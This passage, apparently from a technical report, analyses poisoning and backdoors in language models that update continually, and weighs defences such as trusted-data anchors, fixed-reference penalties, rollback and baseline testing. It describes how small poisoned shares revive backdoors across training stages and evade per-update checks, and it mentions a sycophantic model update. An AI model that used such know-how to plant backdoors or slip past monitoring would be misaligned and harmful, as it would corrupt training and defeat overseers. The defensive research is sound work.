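About 23 poisoned refusal examples, which would have had no effect by themselves, modestly reduced the amount of poisoned data the attacker needed later. The percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so 1.5% in one stage is a different number of examples from 1.5% split between two stages.

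The interaction was stronger with PPO, a method that trains the model against a separate reward model. Poisoning either 2% of the refusal examples or 5% of the preference pairs used for the reward model had almost no effect alone. Doing both revived the backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest. When clean DPO training came between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reward model, the backdoor did not return. A backdoor planted during DPO was harder to remove and persisted into the PPO stage.

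Sanderson and colleagues conclude that testing each stage separately underestimates the risk. The same probably applies to a model that updates every few hours, where a clean test result after one update doesn't prove that earlier poisoned data no longer affects the model. But their experiments had only two or three stages, and hundreds of clean updates might weaken a backdoor further.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied false facts instead of triggers. They continued pre-training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known items, such as the fastest animal or the capital of France. Some of the text gave a plausible wrong answer. When 10% of the text was false, the models preferred the wrong answer 5% to 9% of the time. The rate rose to 27% to 33% when half was false, and to more than 55% when 90% or more was.

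The training text covered only these facts, so the percentages are shares of the text about each fact, not of a normal dataset. In a real update, an attacker might supply 90% of the text about an obscure fact while contributing a tiny share of the total. The models also tended to change their answers abruptly after long stretches of stability. When all the text was false, a shift appeared after about 1,000 steps, or 100,000 tokens. Commonsense reasoning got worse, but scores on alignment benchmarks barely moved, so an operator who looked only at those scores might see no warning before the answers changed.

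### Anchors

An operator can supply the missing pull by mixing trusted data into every update. Suppose 10% of each update is trusted data, with a curvature of 0.5 in a direction where user data have none. The pull then has a strength of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while the push from the user data falls from 0.1 to 0.09. The drift stops at 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 instead of growing forever. This displacement is still large, and reducing it to 0.2 would take 50% trusted data. Trusted data also exert no pull on inputs they don't contain, such as an attacker's secret phrase.

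Trusted data can also speed up training. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* describes a server that plans each step using its own approximation of the honest loss. This reduces the number of rounds needed to reach the error floor but doesn't lower the floor.

A penalty for moving away from a reference model limits drift in every direction, including the flat ones. With a penalty of strength λ, drift in a flat direction stops at b/λ, which is 0.2 for b = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. But the penalty also limits what the model learns from honest users. Where the honest loss has curvature ξ, the model moves only ξ/(ξ + λ) of the way to the weights they would teach it. With λ = 0.5, that fraction is one half if ξ is 0.5 and two millionths if ξ is 0.000001. An operator who uses this penalty to block rare backdoors therefore also blocks rare but useful lessons.

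*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off for an attacker who watches every update and adapts. In its simplest example, a learner estimates a mean one point at a time, with a penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero. The true mean is 1, and 1% of the points come from an attacker who can't go below −10. The attacker lowers the long-run estimate from 1 to 0.89 without a penalty, and from 0.5 to 0.445 with a penalty of strength 1. The penalty therefore halves the attacker's effect, but it lowers the estimate by 0.5 on its own, compared with the 0.11 caused by the attacker when there is no penalty. Bose and colleagues also derive guaranteed limits on the long-run harm and use them to choose the penalty's strength, though so far only for means and linear classifiers.

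For language models, developers usually penalize changes in the probabilities of responses rather than in the weights. If β now stands for the strength of this penalty, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of one response against another by e^(r/β), where r is the difference in their rewards. Suppose an attacker gives a harmful response a reward advantage of r = β, and the original model produces that response once in a million times. If the penalty is always measured against the original model, the response's probability can rise only to about 2.7 in a million, however many updates follow. If the operator instead measures each update against the latest model, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time. The response then appears about 2% of the time after 10 updates and more than half the time after 14.

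A fixed reference therefore limits drift much better than one that moves with the model, but it has to be clean. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, the reference for DPO was the model that the attacker had already poisoned. An old reference also makes it harder for the model to adapt as the world changes, so an operator will eventually want to replace it, preferably with a model trained from scratch on data screened as a whole.

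Rollback restores earlier weights, which removes every change made since, good and bad. T in the drift formula then becomes the number of updates before someone notices the problem. If that takes two weeks, an attacker gets 67 updates, and with the earlier values the drift in a flat direction reaches only 0.067. The operator must also discard the bad data, or retraining will bring the problem back. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update within days because users noticed it. A backdoor gives nobody a reason to roll back, and if it predates the oldest saved model, there is no clean version to restore. There appears to be no published test of rollback against gradual poisoning of a language model.

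Testing each update before keeping it works best against a fixed baseline. If each new model may score up to 0.1 percentage points below the last one, the score can fall 10 points over 100 updates without any update failing the test. A 0.1-point drop is also hard to detect, since the score of a model with 80% accuracy on 10,000 questions has a standard error of 0.4 points. Comparing each candidate with a model from several months ago shows the accumulated loss.

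Kloft and Laskov considered a different kind of test, in which the operator stops learning when the detector raises too many false alarms. As the attacker moves the average, honest traffic starts to fall outside the radius and set off alarms, which reveal the attack. In their analysis, this sharply limits how far the attacker can move the average. The operator of a self-updating model could similarly pause training when complaints or rejected answers rise. That would catch drift that makes the model worse for ordinary users, but not a change confined to prompts that only the attacker sends.
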